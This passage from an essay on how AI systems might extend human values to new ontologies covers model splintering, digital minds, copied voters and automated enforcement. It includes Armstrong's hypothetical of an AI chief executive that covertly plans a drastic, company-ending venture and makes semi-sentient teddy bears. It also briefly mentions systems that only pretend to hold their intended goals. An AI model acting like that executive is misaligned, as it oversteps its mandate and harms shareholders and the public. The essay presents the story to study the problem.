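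If φ matches the paused mind with "dead", the old model correctly predicts that the mind won't respond but wrongly predicts that the button will do nothing. If φ matches it with "alive", the old model correctly predicts that the button will do something but wrongly predicts that the mind will respond. Each map leads to one wrong prediction, but the paused mind's value is 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

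De Blanc's measure favors a compromise, since an outright mistake counts as infinitely bad. Let p be the probability with which φ matches the paused mind with "alive". If the other states match exactly, the total divergence is

−ln p − ln(1 − p)

where the first term is the penalty for failing to predict the revival and the second is the penalty for failing to predict the silence. The total is the same for p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so these two maps fit equally well, although one makes the paused mind worth 0.9 and the other 0.1. The best fit is p = 0.5, which makes it worth half as much as a living patient.

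If the agent gets a second button that does exactly what the first one does, the total error becomes −2 ln p − ln(1 − p), because the measure adds up the errors over all actions. The best fit then moves to p = 2/3, and with three buttons it is 3/4. Each added button increases the value assigned to the paused mind, though it provides no information about that mind. The answer to a moral question therefore depends on an engineering detail, as it did with the choice between recording "biological" as 1 or 2.

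More than one map can fit perfectly. Suppose an agent's goal is to be in the east room of two that look the same, and one action moves it from either room to the other. If the new model also contains two such rooms, φ can match the old east room with either the new east room or the new west room, and both maps fit perfectly because the fit doesn't depend on the rooms' names. An agent could choose between the maps by remembering where it had been. Choosing would be harder if the two states were a machine that feels distress and a machine that only acts distressed, and the agent's model gave them the same readings and behaviour.

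De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and presents it as a starting point. The button example suggests that a faster algorithm wouldn't be enough. Structural similarity is a good guide when the new model has an obvious counterpart for whatever the agent values, but otherwise someone has to specify which similarities matter.

### When translation must succeed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different hidden variables to explain what they observe. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that anyone who knows the variable learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

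Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses, if and only if each part of the world alone determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone, and by the same reasoning of X₂ alone. The "if" half holds because any information the two parts share has to pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable consists of such information.

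Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas gives the temperature, and once that is known, the positions of the molecules in one portion are almost no help in predicting those in a distant one. The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately true. So if de Blanc's agent can still predict the behaviour of the gas after converting to quantum physics, and can still explain how the portions are connected, then even if its new model contains no atoms, it contains the temperature in some form, though the agent would still have to find it.

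But the guarantee covers new theories about familiar things, and the cases that worry pessimists mostly involve new things. For example, according to Franklin and colleagues, people before the twentieth century defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went with it. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Medicine switched to brain death, and would have to switch again if doctors learned to rebuild brains. Surgeons had created people for whom the old signs of death disagreed, without any change in the theories of physics. One could no longer tell from any single sign whether a person was dead, so the theorem's condition failed.

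### Splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong uses a broader set of terms that covers both new theories and new things. In a post with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong defines model splintering as the breakdown of features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world when we move to another. Value splintering happens when this makes a goal, preference or reward function invalid. Concept extrapolation, the response to model splintering, means extending a concept from one model to another. Value extrapolation means doing this for a value or goal.

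Franklin and colleagues argue that this happens so often because human concepts outside mathematics are labels for collections of features that usually occur together. A concept splinters when those features stop occurring together, and parliaments and lexicographers spend much of their time dealing with the consequences.

What to do when a concept stops applying depends on how many plausible successors it has. Armstrong said on AXRP that energy before relativity has a clear successor in energy after it. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and how hot or cold people feel, which were once part of the same idea. An AI that must keep a room at a comfortable temperature can translate the physicist's quantity perfectly and still have to choose between the two on a humid day. The ancient Greek elements have no real successor, though the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond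 will sink still holds.

Values can depend on terms of this last kind. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks us whether animals have souls. We could explain that souls aren't what the altruist really cares about and introduce theories of welfare and moral status, or we could answer yes or no based on what the altruist seems to be asking. Either way, we have to decide what the altruist cares about, and we can't find that in a dictionary of eighteenth-century English. Some readers of the essay replied that "moral status" and "suffering" may be as confused as "soul". If they are right, a specification written in today's best terms could need the same kind of charitable interpretation later.

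Armstrong also told AXRP that making sure the right extension is among the candidates is harder than choosing between them. A system that represents death only as a stopped heart can't check whether people meant brain death, or detect that it needs to check.

### The chief executive and the teddy bears

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong tells a story in which both people and the machine have no precedent to rely on. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximize its share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI avoids crude failures, such as hacking the stock ticker, but turns the company towards making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and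 the company closes for good. As the AI planned from the start, this leaves the shareholders with the only such bears in existence. The bears are good listeners, manage their owners' social media very well, and bring their owners prestige because they are rare.

The story contains two kinds of novelty. First, the AI gave the shareholders something valuable while driving the share price to zero. Nobody expected this, but Armstrong says it isn't a moral surprise. We can estimate what the bears are worth to their owners, compare that with the lost investment, and check whether the AI made the comparison sensibly.

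The second question is whether anyone should make such bears at all. Most people have never considered it and will probably turn to analogies. The bears resemble pets, which people keep without much guilt, but also servants bred to enjoy serving. Armstrong himself wants more time and more information, including whether the bears suffer and what they want. A good enough scientist could supply the factual part of this. But two people who agreed on every fact about the bears might still disagree about whether the pet or the servant is the better comparison. The first step of the collapse argument applies to this disagreement, but hardly at all to the one about the shareholders' money.

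Armstrong is moderately optimistic about how people extend their values to such cases. The result is contingent, and may depend on which analogy occurs to them first or how they heard the story. But it is seldom disastrous, at least when they have to carry out their plans. For example, hardly anyone concludes that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do.

The claim that disasters are rare rests on an impression, and the qualification about carrying out plans may explain much of that apparent rarity. People usually act on a new moral idea slowly, with limited power and among others who object, so many bad extensions are stopped early. A system that acts quickly and on a large scale would lack that protection even if it reasoned exactly as people do. Armstrong also concedes that people are much more likely than AIs to extend their values into active evil, while an AI would more likely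 be lethally indifferent.

### Do people keep their values?

If people regularly carry their values through changes of ontology, machines have at least one working example to imitate. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human case, in which a believer's goals may stop making sense and the person has to rebuild their preferences. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubts that this crisis is severe, since a world of people and matter is not very different from a world of gods, people and matter. That seems right about the ontology but not about the values, because someone whose main aim was to please God is left with an aim that no longer refers to anything.

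Dai also suggests that people's values survived modern physics because people never translated them into it. They still think in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. One reader commented that learning that apples are made of atoms hadn't made them harder to eat. If Dai is right, the apple example shows little about people's ability to translate values, because eating an apple requires no translation. Dai's explanation does suggest a practical design for an AI, which could use the best physics for predictions and keep everyday concepts for its goals. Dai expects this approach to fail for minds with unfamiliar structures or many copies. It also wouldn't help with the teddy bears, because everyday concepts don't fit them.

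Moral history offers better tests. Armstrong's favourite example on AXRP is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He accepts that the result may contradict what the original authors intended, but sees a fairly straight line between the two. A sceptic could say that the line is straight only because people drew it afterwards, from where they ended up. If women had never won the vote, the descendants of those who opposed it might now describe that outcome as faithful to the founders.

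The sceptic's account doesn't fit the order of events very well. In 1848 the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls rewrote the sentence as "all men and women are created equal", 72 years before the United States Constitution guaranteed women the vote. The reformers derived the extension from the old value long before they could know that it would win. But their opponents had read the same sentence without reaching that conclusion, so the words alone didn't compel it.

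Armstrong's slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, give another example, a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person had strong preferences and no need to rank them. By the summer of 1991 Croatia had declared independence, communist rule had ended, and Yugoslavia was falling apart in a war. Someone who now put Croatia first and someone who put Yugoslavia first might have held identical views in 1985, and each could sincerely say that they had stayed true to them. But they can't both have been following an answer that their old values already contained. In this case, extending ordinary human loyalties was also a disaster for many people.

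So people do preserve something, since the old values rule out many outcomes and give reformers premises to argue from. But those values often don't determine which of the remaining outcomes counts as the faithful one. Armstrong accepts this, and told AXRP that there is no true essence of human value to find. Legal equality grew out of people's scattered feelings about fairness, and if a society discarded it and started again from the same feelings, it might arrive at a rather different principle.

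This makes it harder to judge a machine by its explanations. A model trained on the human record can probably give a plausible argument from old values to its decision about the teddy bears, but it could have given an equally plausible one for the opposite decision. A better test would be to train several copies separately on the same record and compare their verdicts before any of them is shown the others' reasons. If they disagreed, the record had not settled the question for them, though agreement might only reflect a shared bias.

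## Digital minds, copies and new forms of power as test cases

If separately trained copies of a model disagreed about the teddy bears, the developers would learn that the human record had left the question open for those copies, but not why. Data can seem to leave a moral question open for four reasons. The facts may be new although the verdict on them is clear, the verdict may depend on a fact that nobody can establish, a principle may split into versions that previously led to the same verdict, or there may be no answer. Specifying a value in advance would help with only some of these, so it matters which kind the feared cases are.

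### New facts, clear verdict

Suppose uploads exist, everyone grants they can suffer, and someone tortures one for fun. Nobody has ever judged such a case, but few people who accepted the description would hesitate to condemn the torture. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss a principle that explains why: the material a mind runs on makes no difference to its moral status, so an upload that functions and feels just as a human does has the same status as the human. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, although a contented digital actor could play a character in pain.

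Even when the facts of a case are quite strange, the right judgment can be clear. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, and argue that experienced time, rather than clock time, matters for such a mind's welfare. If someone locks an upload running at a thousand times human speed in an empty virtual room for a day, the upload experiences about 2.7 years of isolation. Anyone who accepts that calculation can judge the case by what they already think about solitary confinement.

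Formally, the data still leave these cases open. The learner with two weights fitted all its verdicts and could give a suffering digital mind a score of 0, 1 or 3. But that learner was given only verdicts, and the human record also contains people's reasons for them. People who explain why torture is wrong talk about pain, terror and humiliation, and hardly ever about the victim's cells. So the collapse argument's first premise holds here only if we count rules that almost nobody would defend, and a system that had learned people's reasons would hardly need a separate statement about uploads.

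### A fact that nobody can establish

The example assumed that the upload can suffer. In practice, an operator might have no way to find out whether a program that reports pain feels any. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that none of the available tests can settle whether an AI is conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a self-driving car named Herbie whose makers have given it features that leading theories associate with consciousness. He calls Herbie a debatable person, meaning that it is equally reasonable to guess that Herbie is a person or that it is not.

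Brain emulation is also disputed, though it might look like the easier case. In 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced an embodied emulation of a whole fruit fly brain, and its chief executive said the company keeps each run short, partly out of caution about what the fly might experience. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that the demonstration isn't really an upload, because it combines existing models of brain and body, with the body model driving the behaviour.

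Even a system with a perfect formula for the badness of pain would need a probability that the program feels pain. No statement of values could establish whether it does, and human-like concepts couldn't either, because humans can't tell. This kind of factual gap therefore supports neither the pessimists nor the optimists.

Values affect how sure someone must be that a program can feel before they would stop it. Suppose two people agree that there is a 30% chance a program can feel, that stopping it would do 1 unit of harm to its operator, and that letting it run would cause 10 units of suffering if it can feel. The first person multiplies harms by their probability, so they would stop the program whenever the chance that it feels exceeds 10%. The second ignores possible suffering until it is more likely than not, so they would let the program run.

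People vary widely in how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about this threshold in May 2024. The median was 65% among the researchers and 67% among the public, with standard deviations of 27 and 30 percentage points.

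What looks like a missing fact may also be partly a decision that people haven't made. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that a test can measure some quality of a system but can't show, without further interpretation, that this quality amounts to consciousness. If they mean only that the evidence will always be indirect, there is still a fact that people don't know. But if the interpretation is a choice, then the established uses of the word "conscious" don't themselves determine whether it applies in the new case.

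### Disagreement about the facts and about the verdict

Surveys show that people disagree about whether machines can feel. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults in late 2024. They found that 17% thought sentient AIs already existed, 45% thought they didn't, and 38% weren't sure. Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024 was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public, rising to 70% and 60% by 2100.

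Specialists are more inclined to think digital minds are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports forecasts from 67 people working in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The survey counted only systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important.

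Better science might not end the disagreement, because some of it persists even when people assume the same facts. Dreksler and colleagues asked how people should treat an AI that they were confident had subjective experience, and both the public and the researchers were divided over whether society should protect its welfare for its own sake. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect and legal protection, but support for protecting it was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Civil and political rights such as voting were among the least popular proposals. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of the researchers.

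These answers make the torture case look slightly less secure, but they don't overturn it. Protecting a being's welfare is a much broader commitment than not torturing it, and most respondents were probably thinking of chatbots rather than copied people.

A learner would also get different answers from different surveys. Pauketat and colleagues found 66% support for a ban on developing sentient AI. A few months earlier, Dreksler and colleagues had found that 31% of their public sample agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. The questions and answer scales differed, which may explain much of the gap. But when Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 people from Prolific, a recruitment platform that offers samples it describes as representative, support for the ban was 57%. If a system took its values from recorded opinion, those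 values would depend partly on how questions were worded and how respondents were recruited.

The surveys make it hard to argue that the human record already contains a shared verdict on digital minds that a good learner need only extract. They don't show whether the disputed questions have right answers, because people can disagree even when there is a right answer, and they can all agree on a wrong one.

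### Thirty extra votes

Suppose a town of a thousand voters is about to decide something by 510 to 490. Before the vote, an upload named Ada, who is on the losing side, makes 30 copies of herself. The copies vote as she does, and her side wins 520 to 510.

Ada's side wins under "one vote per mind" and loses under "one vote per original person". In every past election the two rules gave the same result, because nobody could copy a voter, so people who fought for universal suffrage had no reason to say which they meant. Shulman and Bostrom mention a third rule, under which people who duplicate themselves have to share their voting power with their copies. Ada and her 30 copies would then have 1/31 of a vote each.

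| Rule | No copies | 30 copies, all voting with Ada | 30 copies, 20 of whom change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 510–490 | 510–520 | 530–500 |
| One vote per original person | 510–490 | 510–490 | 510–490 |
| One vote shared with one's copies | 510–490 | 510–490 | 510.6–489.4 |

Loyal copies are a strong argument against one vote per mind. Anyone who can afford 21 copies can overturn a majority of 20. A supporter of the majority could respond to Ada's 30 copies by making 11, which would bring the vote to 521 to 520, and whoever owned the most computers would soon govern the town. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds.

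One argument against counting only originals is that copies can change their minds. If twenty of Ada's copies live separate lives for a few years and come to disagree with her, that rule gives them no say in the laws that govern them. It excludes them because of how they came into existence, much as earlier societies excluded people because of their birth. If Ada and her copies shared one vote, the copies would have some say, but 1/31 of a vote each would seem strange after forty years of separate life. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.

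Children are the nearest precedent, since parents also create voters, and no country divides a mother's vote among her adult children. But children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and often disagree with their parents. The wait exists to let them mature, with the side effect that parents can't create a majority before the next election. A copy of an adult upload is mature at once, so it can vote immediately if only the purpose of the wait matters. If the side effect matters too, the copy should perhaps wait eighteen years, which would be a fourth rule.

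Shulman and Bostrom suggest a useful test for such restrictions: whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. This test probably rules out unlimited voting by instant copies, but it doesn't settle whether to share votes among copies, make copies wait to vote, or limit how many copies anyone can make. A value can thus firmly exclude some extensions and still leave several open, and the choice among those can matter a great deal to the people who gain or lose by it.

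Whether a copy counts as a "person" can also depend on which right is at issue. Bostrom and Shulman distinguish a being's moral status from the treatment it should receive, and suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might have less political power than other minds with the same status. One of Ada's copies could then count as a full person under the law against torture but have only one thirty-first of a vote.

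The right to continued existence is another example. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that it could take radically different forms in AI and in humans. A human who stays alive keeps their memories and eventually wakes up. A paused upload keeps its memories for as long as someone stores the file, but may never run again. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the final state of the most advanced AIs so that later generations could revive them, and think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of the AIs' running costs on storage. That would protect the upload in the data centre from deletion, but would not settle whether anyone ever has to run it again.

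Such a split can become large in public benefits. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human for a month could keep ten digital minds for a year, so a human would need 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. Suppose a fund has 1,000 units a month, exactly enough for a town's 1,000 humans, and 9,000 digital minds then join. Equal payments give everyone 0.1 units, which is a tenth of what a human needs and twelve times what a digital mind needs. Paying everyone just enough to live on takes 1,075 units, so the fund falls about 7% short. If the fund instead tries to keep as many humans and digital minds alive as possible, it pays the digital minds first, and once they number 120,000 it has nothing left for humans.

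Governments already argue over whether to pay people equally or meet their needs equally, for example when they set benefits for disabled people. But no welfare system has had to choose between recipients whose costs of living differed by a factor of 120.

### Orders without willing hands

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials who had seized power wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its members refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

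This dependence made it hard to distinguish the rule "obey lawful orders" from the rule "obey orders that enough people are willing to carry out." The rules sometimes diverged. In 1957 many officials and residents of Little Rock, Arkansas, refused to accept a court order that opened a white high school to Black students, and President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to enforce it. Yet even Eisenhower needed soldiers who would go, because a lawful order that almost nobody would carry out had little effect.

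Suppose that arresting a country's opposition leaders and their supporters takes 1,000 officers from a force of 10,000. If 40% of the force is willing, the government has 4,000 officers and can proceed. If 3% is willing, it has 300 and the plan fails, even if an emergency law makes the order legal. Now suppose that machines do the work and need only 20 human operators. The 300 willing officers are fifteen times as many as the government needs, so it can carry out an order that 97% of the force would refuse, provided the machines obey lawful orders.

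A system that learned obedience from the historical record would have seen few refusals of this kind, partly because rulers who expected a refusal often didn't give the order. Few soldiers or officials held "do only what enough others are willing to do" as a principle. The protection came mostly from a shortage of people willing to carry out the orders, so a system that copied everyone's values perfectly could still miss it. The vote is different because people did hold the principle that split.

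Simply programming the machines to require wide willingness would also be unwise. That rule might have given the white residents of Little Rock a veto, and many atrocities have had more than enough volunteers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better technology for coordination could reduce despots' need to accommodate elite or popular interests. They propose that autonomous security and military forces should exist only if several stakeholders jointly supervise and control them. This would restore some of the old check by design, though someone would have to choose the stakeholders and decide how many must agree.

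The case isn't remote, since *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes AI-enabled systems, such as drones and software that helps select targets, as a fixture of modern military conflict. Its survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, presented six military uses that varied in lethality and human control. Respondents were not categorically opposed. Support was substantially higher among people who saw AI as beneficial and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, among those who perceived greater risks from it. The scenarios concerned military uses in general, so the results don't show what people would think of an automated police force used against their own opposition, but they suggest that public resistance can't be relied on to keep such forces from being built.

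This case supports the collapse argument better than the others here. If nobody identifies the lost check before the machines go into service, the first failure may also remove the people who would have corrected it. But someone needs to specify only a narrow safeguard against concentrated control, which is far less than a theory of legitimate government.

### Rules with open edges

Such splits are possible because of what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann in 1945 called the open texture of concepts. Suppose that an animal looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life in circumstances where cats never do. Ordinary usage has no ready answer to whether it is still a cat, because speakers never needed one.

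Open texture differs from vagueness. "Heap" is vague, but we can make it more precise by stipulating that a heap has at least a hundred grains. "Cat" has open texture because, even if it has no borderline cases now, no stipulation can guard it against every unforeseen possibility. "Voter" has open texture too, since its meaning in the town was precise until Ada copied herself.

H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into the philosophy of law. In 1958 he discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of doubtful cases. He thought judges can't deduce the answer to a doubtful case from the words of the rule, and must choose based on what they think the rule should achieve. Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's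 purpose, and asked whether the rule would stop veterans from mounting a working military truck in the park as a memorial.

A Tennessee law illustrates Hart's point in the case of digital minds. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that the state has excluded AI, algorithms and machines from its legal definitions of a person. The law's supporters were worried about human-like robots and harm from chatbots. It is unclear whether the law would also strip personhood from a Tennessean who uploads, since an upload is arguably an algorithm running on a machine but may also be the same citizen as before. Legislators specified in advance what doesn't count as a person, yet the paused upload still falls into the penumbra.

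*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* raises a similar objection against Bostrom and Shulman. It argues that in their list they try to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to new circumstances without noticing that the ontology behind the Declaration will no longer hold in them. This seems too sweeping for the torture case, where the concept of "suffering" still applies well enough. The objection is much more convincing for "everyone has the right to vote", because it is hard to say who counts as "everyone".

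### Whether hard cases have right answers

Ronald Dworkin argued that judges still have law to apply in hard cases. In one of his examples, *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to secure an inheritance, and New York's statute on wills contained no exception for murderers. The state's highest court still refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that judges should look for the interpretation that both fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. He thought nearly every hard case has one right answer, even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction.

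A judge following Dworkin would find principles in the record that bear on Ada's case. Democracies punish people who buy votes, and in 1948 Britain abolished the extra votes that some business owners and university graduates had in parliamentary elections. Both facts suggest that money and position shouldn't multiply a person's votes. The extension of the vote to women and to excluded racial groups suggests that nobody should be denied a vote because of the circumstances of their birth. The best way to respect both principles may be to limit copying beforehand and give a full vote to every copy that exists.

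That is a real argument, and a system trained on the same record could probably find it. But another judge might give more weight to reproductive liberty, which Shulman and Bostrom list among the principles that copying brings into conflict, and refuse to limit copying at all. Dworkin could insist that one of the judges is wrong, but if nobody can demonstrate which one, that is almost no help to someone checking an AI.

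Some questions may have no answer. Suppose that scanning destroys the brain of Maria's husband, Tom, and that two uploads wake at the same moment on identical machines, each remembering the wedding. Which of them is married to Maria? Every reason for choosing one is an equally good reason for choosing the other, as with the two identical rooms that de Blanc's method couldn't tell apart. Since they are two people, they can't both be the one man she married. "Neither" is also an odd answer if, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, a brain emulation can constitute survival, because either upload alone would then have counted as Tom. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that someone who knew everything that happened in such a case would have no further fact to learn about which one is Tom.

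Even so, it would be wrong to delete one of the two men to keep the records tidy, or to put both out of the house. There is no correct way to extend "husband" to this case, so a registrar, human or artificial, needs a decision from Maria and the two men. They can make it after the scan, which means no one needs to have specified the answer first.

### Discovery, reflection and no answers

These cases leave open what a moral answer would be, and the collapse argument fares differently depending on that.

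If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, past judgments could equally support two ways of extending values when only one is true. A good enough reasoner might find out which, as a mathematician can settle a question on which past opinion was divided. Requiring people to write the answer down first would then be poor advice, because they would write down their present errors. A specification that satisfied most European governments in 1700, for example, would have permitted slavery. But the step about trust becomes more pressing, since nobody could easily distinguish a system that had discovered a moral truth from one misled by bias.

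People might also dislike what such a system discovered. Shulman and Bostrom describe super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more well-being from the same resources than humans can. On a simple utilitarian view, people should transfer everything to such minds and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. If that view were true, a system that extended morality correctly would not extend human values in a way most people would welcome. Advocates of discovery must therefore still say whether the system should aim at the moral truth or at what people value.

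Others hold that the right moral answer is whatever people would accept after informed reflection. On this view, the surveys don't show that there is no answer, because most respondents have reflected very little. But the answer depends on how the reflection goes, so Armstrong's remark that people's conclusions may depend on which analogy occurs to them first becomes a serious problem. Someone has to say what counts as good reflection and as acceptance free of manipulation. The collapse argument is strongest here, though it supports specifying a procedure, not a list of verdicts.

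It also matters whose acceptance counts. The town's thousand original residents may favour one rule on copying if they reflect alone, and another if Ada's thirty copies join them. Including the copies assumes they are members with a say, which is part of what the reflection was supposed to decide. Designers could even build minds that would accept whatever arrangement the designers preferred. Bostrom and Shulman think that AIs able to evaluate their own creation should be likely to approve of it, but warn that engineered consent doesn't reliably protect the minds that give it.

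If there are no moral answers, the third step of the collapse argument no longer applies, because there is no right extension to state or check against. People would still have preferences about how an AI extends their concepts and, as Carlsmith observes, may want it done their way even if no way is objectively correct. Specifying values would then mean deciding how to extend them, and the pressing questions would be who decides and whether they can still change their minds. In many cases, deciding when the situation arises would work as well as deciding in advance. An automated army is an exception, because it could leave people unable to decide later.

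People don't always have to know which of these views is true before they act. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total welfare would rate the last option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as desirable as having everything themselves, because advanced digital minds would make even 0.01% an enormous fortune. The compromise depends on that wealth and on institutions that stop the super-beneficiaries from taking the humans' share. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue that public deliberation could lead people to agree on how to treat AI systems even if they still disagree about whether those systems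 are conscious. But some choices can't be divided, such as the town's vote, in which one side has to lose.

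## The reply that human-like concepts extend as well as human judgment does

Optimists think people could come to trust a machine with a case like Ada's thirty copies on much the same grounds as they would trust a sensible judge. They reject the third step of the collapse argument, that people can trust a system's inductive bias only by checking it against a statement of which extension is right. Their reasoning goes as follows:

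- Models trained on human data acquire human-like concepts.
- Human-like concepts extend to new cases much as people's own concepts do.
- The human way of extending concepts is the only standard available, or is good enough.
- So nobody has to state the target separately.

### A value function in plain language

In 2023, the year OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the researcher Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for the claims about concepts. He was answering older arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works with its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a parable that Yudkowsky published in 2007, your mother is in a burning building and you wish for her to be far from its centre. A genie takes the wish too literally and throws her out of the building. You forgot to say that you wanted her alive and unburnt, and a wish that covered everything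 you care about would be extremely long.

Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said, without needing a long specification of what they wanted, and that it gave reasonable answers to moral questions. He read Yudkowsky's parable as requiring only the judgments the wisher would make, all of which an ordinary person can make. GPT-4 was already close to meeting that standard.

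This claim is narrower than the claim that GPT-4 understands human values, since a system could understand them and stay silent or lie. Barnett took the value specification problem to be how to produce a function that people can use, which takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. GPT-4 did this openly, in text, about as reliably as an average person, and Barnett expected later models to do it for images and other media. Developers could then use the answers to train other systems. Barnett considered a solution adequate if it was "about as good as humans". Getting the trained system to care about what the function measures was a separate problem, and Barnett didn't claim that anyone had solved it.

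If Barnett is right, the specification can be as short as an instruction to ask the model what is good. One critic answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. That instruction is just as short and gives access to real human judgment, but nobody thinks it makes powerful AI much safer. One of Barnett's defenders replied that the person on the phone thinks slowly, knows nothing about the decision and couldn't check every step of a long plan, whereas a model can read whatever the planning system reads and comment on each step.

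That is a fair answer, but it implies that GPT-4 made human-level judgment available on a large scale without improving it. This helps a great deal where people know the right answer and only lack the time to give it a million times. It helps less with the paused upload, because the person on the phone wouldn't know what to do about it either.

### Learned faces and natural concepts

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses an analogy to suggest that learned values will be close to human ones. The analogy answers another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that value is fragile. If a description of human values leaves out just one thing, such as our dislike of boredom, the best possible future by that description might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like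 a face, yet image generators don't leave out noses. Almost all the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look normal, although one visitor once got a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a system that learns from thousands of examples seldom makes such mistakes.

Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human values d, and asks whether d is small enough, which doesn't require it to be zero. Two people might still disagree somewhat after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went, so human values cover a region. If an AI's values fall inside that region, letting it shape the future is no worse, on average, than letting some other human do so. More data should make d smaller, as long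 as training doesn't produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal.

Whether more data helps depends on where one measures d. In the two-feature example, the distance between the weights (1,0) and (0,1) is 0 on people and rocks but 1 on the suffering digital mind, however many people and rocks the data contain. Similarly, the face generator's training photographs and portraits come from the same range of human faces. Its success shows that it learned that range, but is little evidence of how well it would draw the face of a species that nobody has photographed.

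Some optimists expect learners to agree even on fairly new cases. Their reason is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done the most to develop. According to this hypothesis, very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts because these are the most useful summaries of how the world is organised. Knowing that something is a tree lets you predict its roots, its leaves and how it will look in ten years, so any learner that needs to predict such things has a reason to form the concept.

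The hypothesis is plausible for trees, but it's less clear that "good" is a concept of this kind. Soares, trying to paraphrase Barnett's view, described it as the idea that value is more like "diamond" than like random noise. But a learner's concepts of honesty and kindness could be good enough to predict exactly when people will call an act honest or kind, without determining how much honesty to give up for kindness. A model trained on human writing may pick up the usual trade-offs, but it learns them because people make them, and only as far as people have made them.

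Natural concepts also help least when features that used to occur together no longer do, as with the old signs of death. A person and a model could share the same concept of a voter and both be unsure how to apply it when Ada copies herself. If the hypothesis is true, people and models should agree more often than a pessimist would expect, but they should also tend to get stuck on the same cases.

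### The highest-scoring face

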